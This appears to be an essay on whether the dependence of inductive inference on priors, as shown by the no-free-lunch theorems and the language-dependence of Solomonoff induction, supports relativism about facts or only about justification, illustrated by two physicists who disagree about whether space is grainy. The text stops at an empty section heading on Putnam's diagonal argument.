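# Is there a way the world fundamentally is, or only facts relative to a model's priors?

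## The question and the terms it needs

Metaphysical realism is the view that the world has its objects, properties and structure independently of how anyone conceives or investigates it. Since Immanuel Kant, critics of that view have argued that the mind, or language, supplies part of what people take to be the world's own structure. A more recent criticism comes from statistics and machine learning. A learner has to add assumptions to draw any conclusion from data, and learners who add different assumptions can reach different conclusions from the same data. Some people infer from this that there is no fact about how the world fundamentally is, only facts relative to a set of assumptions.

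Two physicists, Vera and Otto, have read the same journals and accept the same measurements. Vera thinks that space and everything in it consist of discrete grains, far too small for any instrument to resolve. Otto thinks that the world is continuous at every scale. Before the measurements came in, Vera thought the two hypotheses equally probable, while Otto put the odds against grains at a thousand to one. Each has since revised those opinions exactly as probability theory requires. They still disagree, and the question is whether one of them must be wrong.

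"Wrong" could mean unreasonable or mistaken here. Vera and Otto might both be reasonable, meaning that neither has broken a rule of good reasoning, even though one of them is mistaken about space. Or their disagreement might be like one about whether two distant events happen at the same time. In relativity theory, that question has no answer until someone specifies a reference frame, which is a system, tied to a state of motion, for assigning places and times to events.

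### Priors and how evidence moves them

Bayesians represent the strength of a belief, which they call a credence, as a probability from 0 to 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most of them accept two core norms. The first is that credences must be coherent, which means that over a set of possibilities of which exactly one holds, they are never negative and add up to 1. The second is that a reasoner who learns some evidence should lower to 0 the credence of every possibility the evidence excludes, then multiply the others by a common factor so that they again add up to 1. This scaling preserves ratios, so someone who was twice as confident in one surviving possibility as in another remains so, and an opinion held beforehand can persist after the evidence arrives.

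The credences a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing the data are the prior, and those after taking the data into account are the posterior. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the observed data. Easwaran (2011), in *Bayesianism II*, finds that last term confusing, since people speak of the likelihood "of the hypothesis" when they mean how probable the hypothesis makes the data. The ratio of two hypotheses' likelihoods is the Bayes factor. With these terms Bayes' rule takes its odds form, which the University of Dundee's *3.11 Bayes’ rule* also writes out in words:

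posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = ( P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂) ) × ( P(H₁) / P(H₂) )

Here H₁ and H₂ are the hypotheses, E is the evidence, and P(H₁|E) is the probability of H₁ given E. Statistics notes from MIT OpenCourseWare apply the rule to Marfan syndrome, a rare inherited disorder that often affects the eyes. One person in 15,000 has the syndrome, and one eye feature appears in 70% of people who have it and 7% of people who do not. The Bayes factor is 0.7 divided by 0.07, or 10, so finding the feature raises a patient's odds of having the syndrome from about 1 to 15,000 to about 1 to 1,500. The feature is strong evidence for the syndrome, but the syndrome is so rare that a patient with the feature still almost certainly does not have it.

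Suppose the physicists' measurements are likewise ten times as probable if there are grains as if there are none. Vera moves from even odds to ten to one in favour of grains. Otto moves from a thousand to one against to a hundred to one against. They agree about the weight of the evidence. Even this agreement depends on each hypothesis giving the measurements a definite probability. "There are grains of some size" does so only once a reasoner has assigned credences to the possible sizes, and then part of the prior enters the Bayes factor too. If each possible observation were as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, the two would be empirically equivalent. The Bayes factor would then always be 1, and the odds would never move from the prior odds.

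Neither physicist is unreasonable by the standard of coherence alone. After a hundred black ravens, some coherent priors raise the credence that the next raven will be black and others lower it. Subjective Bayesians accept this consequence and permit every coherent prior. Objective Bayesians add further norms, above all the principle of indifference, which requires credence to be spread evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason to do otherwise. They might well ask Otto to defend his odds of a thousand to one. The two camps disagree about how to reason, not about whether space has grains.

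Many learners, including most machine-learning systems, have no explicit prior. The broader term that covers them is inductive bias, which means whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit the same data. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) describe two ways of supplying this bias in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. A Bayesian states it at the start, as a prior. Frequentist statisticians, who test hypotheses without giving them probabilities, supply it bit by bit, each time they choose which hypothesis to test next. The frequentist approach suits working scientists, who can often make a good guess without being able to write down the beliefs behind it.

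### What realism asserts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) uses "the structure of the world" to mean the objects, properties and relations that the world contains. Metaphysical anti-realists deny either that there is such structure or that it is independent of how we conceive it. An argument for the existence of numbers, which the entry takes from Peter van Inwagen, shows how these denials differ. Some objects have both mass and volume. The average density of such an object is a ratio, and ratios are numbers, so there are numbers. An intuitionist, who regards numbers as mental constructions, can accept every step, because the argument establishes that numbers exist but leaves open whether they would exist without minds.

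Independence has to be defined carefully because minds are part of the world. The taste of espresso depends on somebody tasting it, but a realist claims that the experience occurs whatever anyone believes about it. On this view, if our descendants all came to dismiss conscious experience as an illusion, they would be mistaken.

The word "fundamentally" adds a requirement about the terms used to state the facts. In *Writing the Book of the World*, Sider calls a fact fundamental when it is stated in terms that "carve at the joints", meaning that their divisions match the world's own. "Green" does better by this standard than "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented term for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Someone could accept that the world is independent of us and still deny that any vocabulary matches its divisions better than the rest.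 Much of the opposition to a single description of reality comes from people who hold roughly that position, so an argument that refutes the idea of a privileged vocabulary may not refute the existence of an independent world.

Metaphysical realism is also weaker than scientific realism, the view that successful scientific theories are at least roughly true of the things they describe, including things nobody can observe. Someone can treat electrons as a device for predicting instrument readings and still believe that whatever exists is independent of us. If physics turned out to use neither grains nor a continuum, Vera and Otto would both be wrong, but this would not count against metaphysical realism.

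Theories of truth cause more trouble, because some philosophers use them to define realism. Michael Dummett identified realism with bivalence, the principle that every meaningful, non-vague statement is either true or false, even one such as "Julius Caesar's heart skipped a beat as he crossed the Rubicon". Hilary Putnam took realists to hold that truth is a correspondence between words and independent things. Many realists reject both definitions. Deflationists about truth, for example, think that calling a sentence true is just asserting it, so the notion of truth can't be used to state a metaphysical doctrine. Realists have also complained, with some justice, that anti-realist arguments often count against the correspondence theory but not against realism about the world. It is therefore safer to state realism as a claim about what exists.

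A fact of the matter is something that makes one answer to a question correct, whoever asks and whatever they assume. There are two ways to deny that a question has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Anti-Realism about Metaphysics* defines non-factualism about a question as the view that no answer to it is true. Relativism about facts is the view that claims of some kind can be true, but only relative to a parameter such as a frame, a scheme or a prior. A non-factualist would say that neither Vera nor Otto is right, while a relativist would say that "there are grains" is true relative to Vera's prior and false relative to Otto's.

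### Relative justification, relative meaning, relative fact

People who say that everything is relative to one's assumptions may mean any of three things. Relative justification is the claim that what it is reasonable to believe, given some data, depends on a prior. Relative meaning is the claim that what one's words mean depends on a conceptual scheme, a way of dividing the world into objects and kinds. Relative fact is the claim that the facts themselves depend on a prior or a scheme.

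Relative justification has good support, and some of its firmest defenders make no claim of relative fact. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, argues that all learning proceeds from a set of prior beliefs and that no notion of simplicity is privileged. His formal model nonetheless contains exactly one sequence of data that a given learner will go on to observe from a given process, and he calls it the true hypothesis. Learners differ in how much probability they give to it, and their differing does nothing to the sequence. (The truth in question is a truth about future observations, to be sure, and a relativist could accept it while denying that anything definite lies behind them.)

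Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, defend relative justification for standard learning algorithms. Such an algorithm takes as input the data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules that the user has chosen. One can reasonably ask it to do as well as possible relative to that model, and learning theory can show that some algorithms do this better than others. One of their examples is predicting from temperature, colour and smell whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty. The user's choice of model determines what can be guaranteed about the algorithm's performance, but whether any rule in the model predicts well depends on the oatmeal.

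The standard illustration of relative meaning is a dispute in a bar. Jack and Jill agree that a friend's drink is vodka and green apple liqueur in a V-shaped glass, but they disagree over whether it is a martini. Jill uses the word for gin with a splash of vermouth, while Jack uses it for any alcoholic drink in a glass of that shape. Each says something true in their own sense of the word, and the contents of the glass are the same for both. Vera and Otto's quarrel might dissolve in the same way if they meant different things by "grain". In the case as described they mean the same thing, so their quarrel can't be resolved this way.

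What someone is justified in believing can depend on their priors even when the facts do not. Suppose somebody drops a coin into a steel box, shakes it and welds the lid shut. Vera gives heads a credence of one half. Otto, who already suspected that coins used this way are weighted, gives it nine tenths. Both are coherent and have the same data. The coin still lies one way up, and if they opened the box they would see the same face. Now suppose somebody melts the box down unopened, leaving no trace of how the coin lay. The two credences can then never be tested, but it is hard to see how melting the box could have undone the fact of which way up the coin lay the day before.

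The past has many such cases. The number of dinosaurs that ever lived was odd or even, and almost certainly nobody will find out which. Two reasoners may lean different ways, but that doesn't change the number.

Dummett and his followers reject truths that nobody could detect. They decline to assert even that Socrates either sneezed in his sleep on the night before he took the hemlock or did not. They argue from the theory of meaning that a speaker's grasp of a sentence must show in how the speaker uses it, and that speakers can respond only to conditions they can recognize. This argument does not involve priors, so even if it succeeds, a further premise is needed to infer "what is the case depends on my prior" from "what I may believe depends on my prior".

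In the box example, Vera and Otto share the concepts of a coin and of heads, and they know what it would mean to open the lid and check. A question about the ultimate constituents of the world may come with neither shared concepts nor a comparable way to check the answer. So the example shows that relative justification does not in general imply relative facts, but it does not prove that there is a fact about grains.

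### From conceptual schemes to priors

Kant gave the question its modern shape by distinguishing appearances, which in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* "somehow depend on our minds", from things in themselves, which do not. In his view, we can know only appearances, which include everything we encounter in space and time. He still held that things in themselves exist and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Transcendental Idealism*, that they affect us and activate our senses.

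Twentieth-century philosophers gave language the role that earlier philosophers had given the mind. Carnap (1950), in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, separated questions asked within a linguistic framework, such as whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk, from the question of whether the whole world of things is real. He took the second to be at bottom a practical question about which language to use. Goodman, in *Ways of Worldmaking*, saw himself as continuing a line of thought in which Kant replaced the structure of the world with that of the mind, and C. I. Lewis replaced the structure of the mind with that of concepts. Goodman turned instead to the symbol systems of science, art and everyday talk, and called the result "a radical relativism under rigorous restraints". W. V. Quine, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, judged physical theory to be "ninety-nine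 parts conceptualization to one part observation" and wondered whether some utterly different theory might fit every observation equally well. Putnam argued that which objects exist depends on the scheme one uses to classify them.

The realist answer has changed little over the same period. McGinn, in *Against World-Making*, points out that some world had to exist before there were minds to make versions of it. Because "metaphysics is not epistemology," he writes, one can accept this without thinking our knowledge of that world is infallible.

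The vocabulary of priors made this old dispute more precise. Nobody could say exactly what a conceptual scheme was or how much two of them differed, but a prior is a set of numbers, so one can write down two priors, update both on the same data and prove theorems about the results. The older vocabulary also translates at least partly into the newer one. In one of the constructions that Muhlstein discusses, a learner gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. The length of a description depends on the language, so choosing a language, the kind of choice Carnap left to convenience, becomes choosing a prior. Kant's thought that the mind must contribute something before it can learn anything from experience also has a counterpart. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a learner cannot get its first bias from experience, because learning from experience which biases work is itself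 a learning problem and needs its own bias.

Kant, though, thought that all human beings share the same forms of experience. Coherent priors can differ without limit between learners, so a relativism built on them threatens to give each learner a separate world. It also faces a difficulty that Kant's view did not. A prior is a distribution of credence over hypotheses, and Otto's thousand to one is most naturally read as doubt about whether the world contains grains. A relativist who denies that there is any fact about grains beyond the priors has to explain what Otto is doubting.

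## Why every inference needs prior assumptions

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic reason for thinking that nobody, including Otto, can escape such a quarrel by dropping their prior and relying on the measurements alone. He argued that whenever people draw conclusions about things they have not observed from things they have, they rely on the principle that nature is uniform, so that the unobserved will resemble the observed. Logic cannot establish this principle, because one can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change tomorrow. Experience cannot establish it either, since someone who argues that nature will stay uniform because it always has is already assuming that the future will resemble the past.

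This is the problem of induction. Hume thought such inferences come from custom, not reason. De Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, distinguishes interpreters who think he was asking what justifies the inferences from those who think he was asking only which part of the mind produces them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, some philosophers have tried to solve the problem, and a significant number have accepted that it has no solution.

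In the 1950s Goodman made the problem worse with the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and has been examined before a set date, say the coming New Year, or if it is blue and has not been examined before then. If every emerald examined so far was green, then every one was also grue. Someone who expects the pattern to continue could expect the emeralds first examined next year to be green, but could equally expect them to be grue, which would make them blue. Both expectations extend an observed regularity into the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude from this that even with a guarantee that induction works, we would not know how to do it, because the past always contains more than one pattern.

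The definition of "grue" mentions a date only because we start from "green" and "blue", so the date doesn't show that the word is artificial. People who grew up with "grue", and with "bleen" for things that are blue if examined before the New Year and green otherwise, would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the New Year and bleen otherwise". David Lewis later argued that green is a more natural property than grue, whatever language one speaks. Even if he was right, no one learned that from the emeralds. As *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) observes, induction cannot certify the choice of respects in which the future is supposed to resemble the past.

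### The counting argument

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others began to prove in the 1990s, give Hume's point a mathematical form. Ebtekar and colleagues state a version that needs only counting. Take a function that assigns one of k possible outputs to each of n possible inputs. A learner sees the outputs for m of the inputs, where m is less than n, and has to predict the output for some input it has not seen. Then:

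kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the observations, and exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these give each possible output at the unseen input.

To prove this, we can treat a function as a list of n outputs, one for each input. The observations fix m of these outputs. Each of the other n − m can take k values, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the observations. Fixing the output for the unseen input leaves n − m − 1 outputs open, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those functions give that output, whichever output it is. Any prediction therefore agrees with one in k of the functions that fit, whatever method the learner used.

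Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with arithmetic modulo 19, in which the numbers run from 0 to 18 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. A learner finds that the inputs 4, 8 and 11 have the outputs 4, 8 and 11, and has to predict the output for 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and about 15 quintillion of them give each of the 19 possible answers. Most people would guess that f(x) = x, and so predict 0. But consider the cubic

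g(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

The function g fits just as well, because the added product is zero at each of the three observed inputs. At x = 0 the product is (−4)(−8)(−11), or −352, which equals 9 modulo 19, so g predicts 9. Multiplying the added product by each whole number c from 0 to 18 gives 19 functions that fit the data, including f (c = 0) and g (c = 1). At x = 0 these functions take the value 9c modulo 19, and because 19 is prime, they produce each of the 19 possible answers exactly once.

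Both f and g belong to small families of functions, so a statistician can't prefer f for that reason alone. Family size matters because when a member of a small family fits the data, the fit is less likely to be luck. Of the 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less modulo 19, only 361 are straight lines like f, and only 361 have the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, like g. The second family looks rigged, and Ebtekar and colleagues did build it from g after choosing the data. Yet if g is the true function, the rigged family predicts well and the straight lines predict badly, and if f is the true function, the reverse holds. The three observations don't favour either family, just as the observed emeralds don't favour green over grue.

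Trying to avoid bias doesn't help. A Bayesian who gives every function the same prior probability will still give each answer a probability of 1/19 after the three observations. A frequentist could pick one of the fitting functions at random and test it on fresh data, but would almost always have to reject it. Picking again until one passes is no better, because its outputs are still random for every input outside the test.

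### Why experience cannot supply the first bias

Ebtekar and colleagues use a corollary to argue that people need prior assumptions even to learn from experience which patterns to trust, such as straight lines over cubics rigged to fit three points. Suppose a learner faces a series of prediction problems and even finds out the whole function behind each one before meeting the next. Any of kⁿ functions could lie behind each problem. If we number these functions, the series is itself a function, which assigns to each problem the number of the function behind it. The counting argument therefore applies to the series too. However many problems the learner has solved, each of the kⁿ functions lies behind the next problem in an equal share of the remaining possibilities.

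Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, tells an academic version of this story. Professor Smith's algorithms have outperformed Professor Jones's on most past problems. By the theorem, there are as many universes in which Jones's algorithms do better from now on as universes in which Smith's do, even though it would be natural to bet on Smith again.

In a toy population studied by Ebtekar and colleagues, natural selection works exactly as Bayes' rule does, with the first population as the prior. They use it to test whether evolution can do without prior assumptions, since our microbial ancestors presumably knew very little and their descendants predict rather well. Each creature's genes make it compute some function modulo 19. Every day the creatures face one input, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all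 the survivors compute functions that fit those three observations. Whether they do better than chance on the fourth day depends on the starting population. If it contained every function in equal numbers, only one in 19 of them survives a new input, which is no better than chance.

Real life did not begin with such an even mixture, because molecules form simple computing machines more readily than complicated ones. Functions that simple circuits can compute were therefore probably common from the start, so chemistry may have supplied the first bias. This would explain how creatures came to predict well, but it would not justify the bias. The bias will keep helping them only if their surroundings continue to suit it, and Hume asked whether they will.

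### Justification given a prior

Most Bayesians accept that inference requires a prior and do not regard this as a defeat. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes an "establishment view" that goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. On this view, rationality requires the two core Bayesian norms, coherence and conditionalization (the updating rule), but puts no further constraint on the prior, which expresses a person's inductive assumptions. Nobody can justify these assumptions absolutely, so an inductive inference is at most justified conditional on them.

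Colin Howson gave the view its classic defence in *Hume's Problem* (2000), where he compared induction with deduction. A valid deductive argument doesn't establish its own premises, and nobody objects to that. He wrote that in induction too "you must put synthetic judgments in to get synthetic judgments out". A synthetic judgment is one whose truth depends on how the world is, and not just on the meanings of words. Otto's odds of a thousand to one against grains would be such a premise, and his hundred to one would be the conclusion that follows from it and the measurements.

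De Canson argues that the comparison breaks down. Conditionalization requires Otto to keep as much of his old opinion as the evidence allows, but it's unclear why he should keep any of it if it was a mere prejudice. Anyone who insists that he stick to his prior is endorsing it, so one can't justify the rule without taking a position on the prior. She finds the same dependence in Hilary Greaves and David Wallace's argument for conditionalization. They show that a reasoner who follows the rule can expect to end up with the most accurate credences. But the reasoner calculates that expectation from the prior, so it gives no reason to follow the rule if the prior has no authority.

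How much this damages the Bayesian view depends on how one reads the rule. On a narrow reading, anyone with Otto's prior ought to adopt the posterior it leads to. De Canson thinks Howson needs this reading, since he wanted a logic that tells people what to infer. Sterkenburg notes that Howson did not count conditionalization among the core principles of Bayesianism, so de Canson's target is partly a reconstruction. On a wide reading, people ought only to avoid a mismatch between prior, evidence and posterior. Otto could comply by moving to a hundred to one, or by admitting that he should never have started at a thousand to one.

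The wide reading seems to survive de Canson's argument, but on that reading, calling Otto's posterior justified relative to his prior means only that the two fit together. Ramsey, whom Howson claimed as a forebear, had already seen this problem. He thought that conditionalization yields justified credences only if the initial ones are justified, and that it is meaningless to ask whether they are. He looked instead for habits of thought that lead to mostly true beliefs, a standard that compares beliefs with something other than the prior behind them.

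### How much the theorems show

The counting argument contains no probabilities. The claim that made the theorems famous, that all learning algorithms are equally good on average, also requires weighting the possibilities. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who guesses on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, going only by the mornings before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible algorithms. Every algorithm is right all three times in one history and wrong all three times in another. It makes one mistake in three of the remaining histories and two mistakes in the other three. If the eight histories are equally probable, every algorithm has an expected error rate of one half.

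That "if" is a large assumption. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. Under a uniform distribution over all possible sequences of sky colours, tomorrow's sky is as likely to be green as blue. Anyone who holds this prior is certain in advance that the past carries no information about the future, even though a uniform prior may look like the absence of an opinion. Sterkenburg and Grünwald grant that all algorithms are equivalent in a universe where learning is impossible, but they object that Wolpert has given no reason to weight the possibilities as if ours were such a universe.

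Wolpert replies that he uses the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool and does not recommend it as a belief. He also points out that rejecting it is not enough to determine which algorithm to use. Scientists commonly use cross-validation, in which they hold back some of the data and choose the algorithm that predicts the held-back data best. In anti-cross-validation, they would choose the algorithm that predicts it worst. Almost nobody would do this, yet averaged evenly over all possible priors, it works as well as cross-validation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that averaging evenly over priors is the same uniform assumption, now applied to the priors themselves, and they seem right. Without that assumption, Wolpert cannot claim that all algorithms are equivalent.

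A weaker result still holds without averaging. No algorithm that works from data alone succeeds wherever some other algorithm would. Sterkenburg sets out an argument of this kind that Putnam published in 1963. For any computer program that gives probabilities for the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can build a sequence it will never learn by running the program at each step and writing down whichever digit it rates as less probable (or either, if they tie). The sequence still follows a rule, since a second program can compute it and so predict every digit correctly. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves several stronger results. If success means being right about every digit from some point on, then the infinite sequences on which any given method succeeds could be numbered in a list, but it fails on too many for any list to include.

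These results concern what is possible. They don't imply that the actual world is one of the hostile cases, or suggest that there is no actual case. When Wolpert applies his theorems to physics, each function stands for the laws of a universe, and scientists in two different universes may have the same data and be unable to tell which universe they are in. This supports the view that justification is relative to priors, but it describes scientists who don't know the laws of their own universe. A relativist about facts would have to describe the situation differently.

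The theorems also leave room for preferring some algorithms to others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald recommend judging cross-validation relative to the candidates it chooses among. By that standard, learning theory supports it over anti-cross-validation, because it tends to select a candidate close to the best available. But the standard guarantees require new cases to come from the same probability distribution as the old ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature.

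The philosopher Elliott Sober accused Hume of a logical slip in thinking that all induction assumes the uniformity of nature. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it does not follow that every inference needs the same one. A doctor who looks for Marfan syndrome has to assume that its signs are about as common now as when researchers counted them, but needs no view about emeralds. If someone asks for a reason to believe that assumption, the doctor will have to give another inductive inference, which rests on another assumption, so Hume's circle becomes a regress. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think this answers the sceptic, but they think it is closer to how justification works in actual enquiry.

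In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) call the theorems' assumptions "completely misaligned with the real world", where data are highly structured. A random string of 0s and 1s almost never has a description much shorter than itself. The chance of shortening it by k bits or more is at most 2¹⁻ᵏ, which for 100 bits is less than one in 10²⁹. Yet Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to greatly compress the labels in image and tabular datasets. They also arranged tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks as if they were pictures, and trained networks of a kind designed for photographs on them. The networks predicted well, although the tables had no spatial structure. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real problems share much of their structure and that neural networks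 are biased towards that structure.

This evidence counts heavily against the idea that nature's labels are random. Anyone who gave even a modest prior probability to some suitable kind of order would have to abandon that idea, although someone with a strictly uniform prior over functions would not change their mind. But the reply does assume a prior when it concludes that the next set of data will be orderly too. Consider the hypothesis that labels are orderly until the New Year and random from then on, which is a version of grue applied to order itself. It gives all the data collected so far the same probability as the hypothesis that labels will stay orderly, so the Bayes factor between the two is 1 and only the prior odds can favor one over the other.

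Some replies to the no-free-lunch theorems openly rely on a prior assumption. Lattimore and Hutter get an algorithm that beats chance by replacing the uniform prior with one that favours functions with short programs. Wolpert regards this as entirely consistent with his theorems. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) describe a common way of escaping no free lunch as closely related to the principle of uniformity, which Hume said people assume without justification. They still think the assumption is reasonable, because giving it up would make general learning futile, and that "contradicts our experience". Hume would object that relying on past experience already assumes uniformity.

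It would be unreasonable to stop expecting emeralds to be green on these grounds, and Goldblum and colleagues may well be right about the kind of order the world contains. But their reply doesn't help Vera and Otto much. Success with airline delays and photographs is some evidence that simple patterns predict well, but a grainy world and a continuous one might both be simple, and which is simpler may depend on the language used to describe them.

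## Whether any measure of simplicity is privileged

If one measure of simplicity were correct, and there were a reason to expect simple hypotheses to be true, Vera and Otto could calculate their starting odds instead of arguing about them. Ray Solomonoff made the best-known attempt at such a prior in 1964. He proposed that a learner should consider every hypothesis a computer could work out and give more probability to those with shorter programs. This puts numbers on Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler explanation. Rathmanner and Hutter defend the proposal in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* and call the resulting prior "completely objective".

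### Programs as descriptions

The phrase "one thousand 9s in a row" completely describes a string of a thousand digits, while a random string that long almost never has so short a description. Description length therefore looks like a good measure of complexity, except that it depends on the language. Solomonoff and the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov each had the idea of using programs for a universal computer as the descriptions. A universal computer is a machine that can imitate any other computer once it has the right program, as an ordinary laptop could if its memory never ran out. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length, in binary digits or bits, of the shortest program p that makes the universal computer U print x:

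K_U(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

To define the Solomonoff prior, imagine feeding U an endless string of random bits, one for each toss of a fair coin. The prior probability that the data begin with x is the probability that U's output begins with x. Since any given program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ,

M_U(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

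where each program stops at the last bit it needs, so that none counts twice. A 20-bit program thus starts with about a thousand times the weight of a 30-bit one. The learner then updates in the usual way, dropping the programs that the data contradict. If the data follow a rule that a computer could follow, the number of wrong predictions is at most about the complexity of that rule, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

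All this still depends on U. The standard reply is the invariance theorem, which has a short proof. Let U and V be two universal computers. Because V can imitate U, there is a finite program, called an interpreter, that makes V treat whatever follows it exactly as U would. If we put this interpreter in front of any program for U, V will print the same output. A description on V therefore never needs to be longer than the one on U by more than the length of the interpreter. The same holds in the other direction, so

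|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x,

where c is the length of the longer interpreter. It depends on the two computers but not on x. The two Solomonoff priors likewise differ by at most a constant factor. The physicist Markus Müller, who builds on such a prior in *Law without law* (2017), takes results of this kind as a reason to pick a universal computer arbitrarily and move on.

### What the constant hides

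A constant matters little as evidence grows without limit, but nobody has unlimited data. Suppose each interpreter takes 300 bits, about as much as 38 characters of ordinary text. Suppose also that "the world is continuous" is equally long in Vera's language and in Otto's, while "there are grains" is 300 bits longer in Otto's. Their prior odds then differ by a factor of 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so Otto would need 300 bits of evidence for grains to reach the odds at which Vera began. A measurement ten times as probable if there are grains as if the world is continuous supplies about 3.3 bits, so he would need about ninety independent measurements like this, all favoring grains. The theorem allows a gap of up to 600 bits, because Otto's language might also make the statement that the world is continuous 300 bits shorter than it is in Vera's.

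As Sterkenburg points out, how reassuring the theorem is depends on what we fix first. If we fix two computers and let the data grow, the difference between the two complexities, divided by the length of the data, goes to zero. But we can also start with fixed data and find two computers whose complexities for it differ by as much as we like. Scientists choosing a language have a fixed body of data, so the second, less reassuring case applies to them.

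A universal computer can be rigged to make any hypothesis simple. Let U be an ordinary universal computer and h any hypothesis, however complicated. Let V be a computer that prints the predictions of h if its program begins with 0, and otherwise ignores the first bit and runs the rest as U would. V is universal, since it can run any of U's programs with a 1 added to the front. But h now has a one-bit program, which gives it half of the prior probability.

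Muhlstein proves two theorems along these lines. The first is that for any finite set of hypotheses and any ordering of them, there is a language in which their probabilities follow that order. If the hypotheses all fit the data so far, it follows that the choice of language can outweigh any finite amount of data, which is the second theorem. Someone who has seen a million green emeralds may use a language in which "all emeralds are grue" is much shorter than "all emeralds are green", and so expect the emeralds first examined next year to be blue. Muhlstein admits that some of his results are "rather informal", but these two are easy to check with the rigged computer.

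Rathmanner and Hutter grant that when there are few data, some computer will predict any given continuation. They recommend putting everything science has already learned before the new data, which makes the string so long that the choice of computer hardly matters. This is a good answer for two languages with short interpreters, but it does not work for all languages at once, because all scientific knowledge is also a finite string, and Muhlstein's second theorem applies to it.

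For a learner that acts as well as predicts, the effect of the language may never disappear. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter found that no invariance theorem holds for AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a Solomonoff prior to choose its actions. An agent gets evidence only about what it tries, and AIXI does not explore enough to correct a bad prior. Otto would be in the same position if his prior made it look disastrous to build the only instrument that could detect grains.

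### Whether some languages are better than others

Muhlstein also argues that no language is privileged as the simplest, because whichever one we take as the standard comes out simplest. If the standard is a language D, any other language comes out as more complex because it needs an interpreter to run on D. If we take one of those others as the standard instead, D needs the interpreter and comes out as more complex.

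This shows that we cannot find the best language by measuring each one by its own standard, just as we cannot find the longest ruler by measuring each ruler against itself. Some languages may still be better than others.

The symmetry is also incomplete, because the two interpreters can have very different lengths. The rigged computer V needs only one bit to imitate U, but U needs about as many bits to imitate V as it takes to describe h, which might be millions. V is still the simplest computer by its own measure, but only by one bit, and by U's measure it is very complex. One might therefore call a computer natural if other computers can imitate it with a short interpreter.

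In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to define a measure of simplicity that did not depend on an initial choice of computer. He considered a process in which universal computers imitate one another at random. If the process settled into stable long-run frequencies, these would give each computer a probability, with low probabilities for unnatural computers. He proved that no such frequencies exist for the set of all universal computers, and he thinks the reason suggests that every other attempt must fail too. Restricting the process to a smaller class of computers might remove some of the dependence, but would require choosing the class.

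Rathmanner and Hutter suggest a looser test, on which a computer is natural if it has a short interpreter on some reference machine that everyone accepts. Ordinary programming languages would pass. If someone hid a long string inside a new language to make the string look simple, the whole string would reappear once the program was translated into the processor's own instructions. But there is no agreed reference machine, and they acknowledge that choosing the most natural one would be circular. The test can therefore expose a rigged language to people who already use ordinary ones, but it can't persuade someone who starts from V.

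The case of Vera and Otto is harder because neither of their languages has to be rigged. A comment on the forum post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* suggests that Turing machines, the step-by-step computers the theory usually relies on, favour worlds made of discrete cells, and that some other basis would favour simple continuous mathematics. If that is right, Vera and Otto could both apply Occam's razor correctly and reach opposite conclusions, and the usual choice of a Turing machine would favour Vera's.

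Even if there is no logical basis for ranking the languages, some may serve a learner better than others. Suppose the laws behind the data can be written as a 500-bit program in one language but need a million bits in another. A learner using the first language will make at most about 500 mistakes, while the limit for a learner using the second is about a million. Which language does better depends on the laws. Muhlstein's own account requires such differences, since he judges a learner by how much probability it gives to the data that will actually arrive. He thinks human ideas of simplicity work well because people inherit them from a long history of learning through evolution, culture and science.

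A realist like Sider would say that some vocabulary matches the way the world is actually divided. Muhlstein's theorems are compatible with this. They imply only that nobody could identify that vocabulary by reasoning alone, and that for any finite amount of data, someone whose language was different enough could remain unconvinced.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

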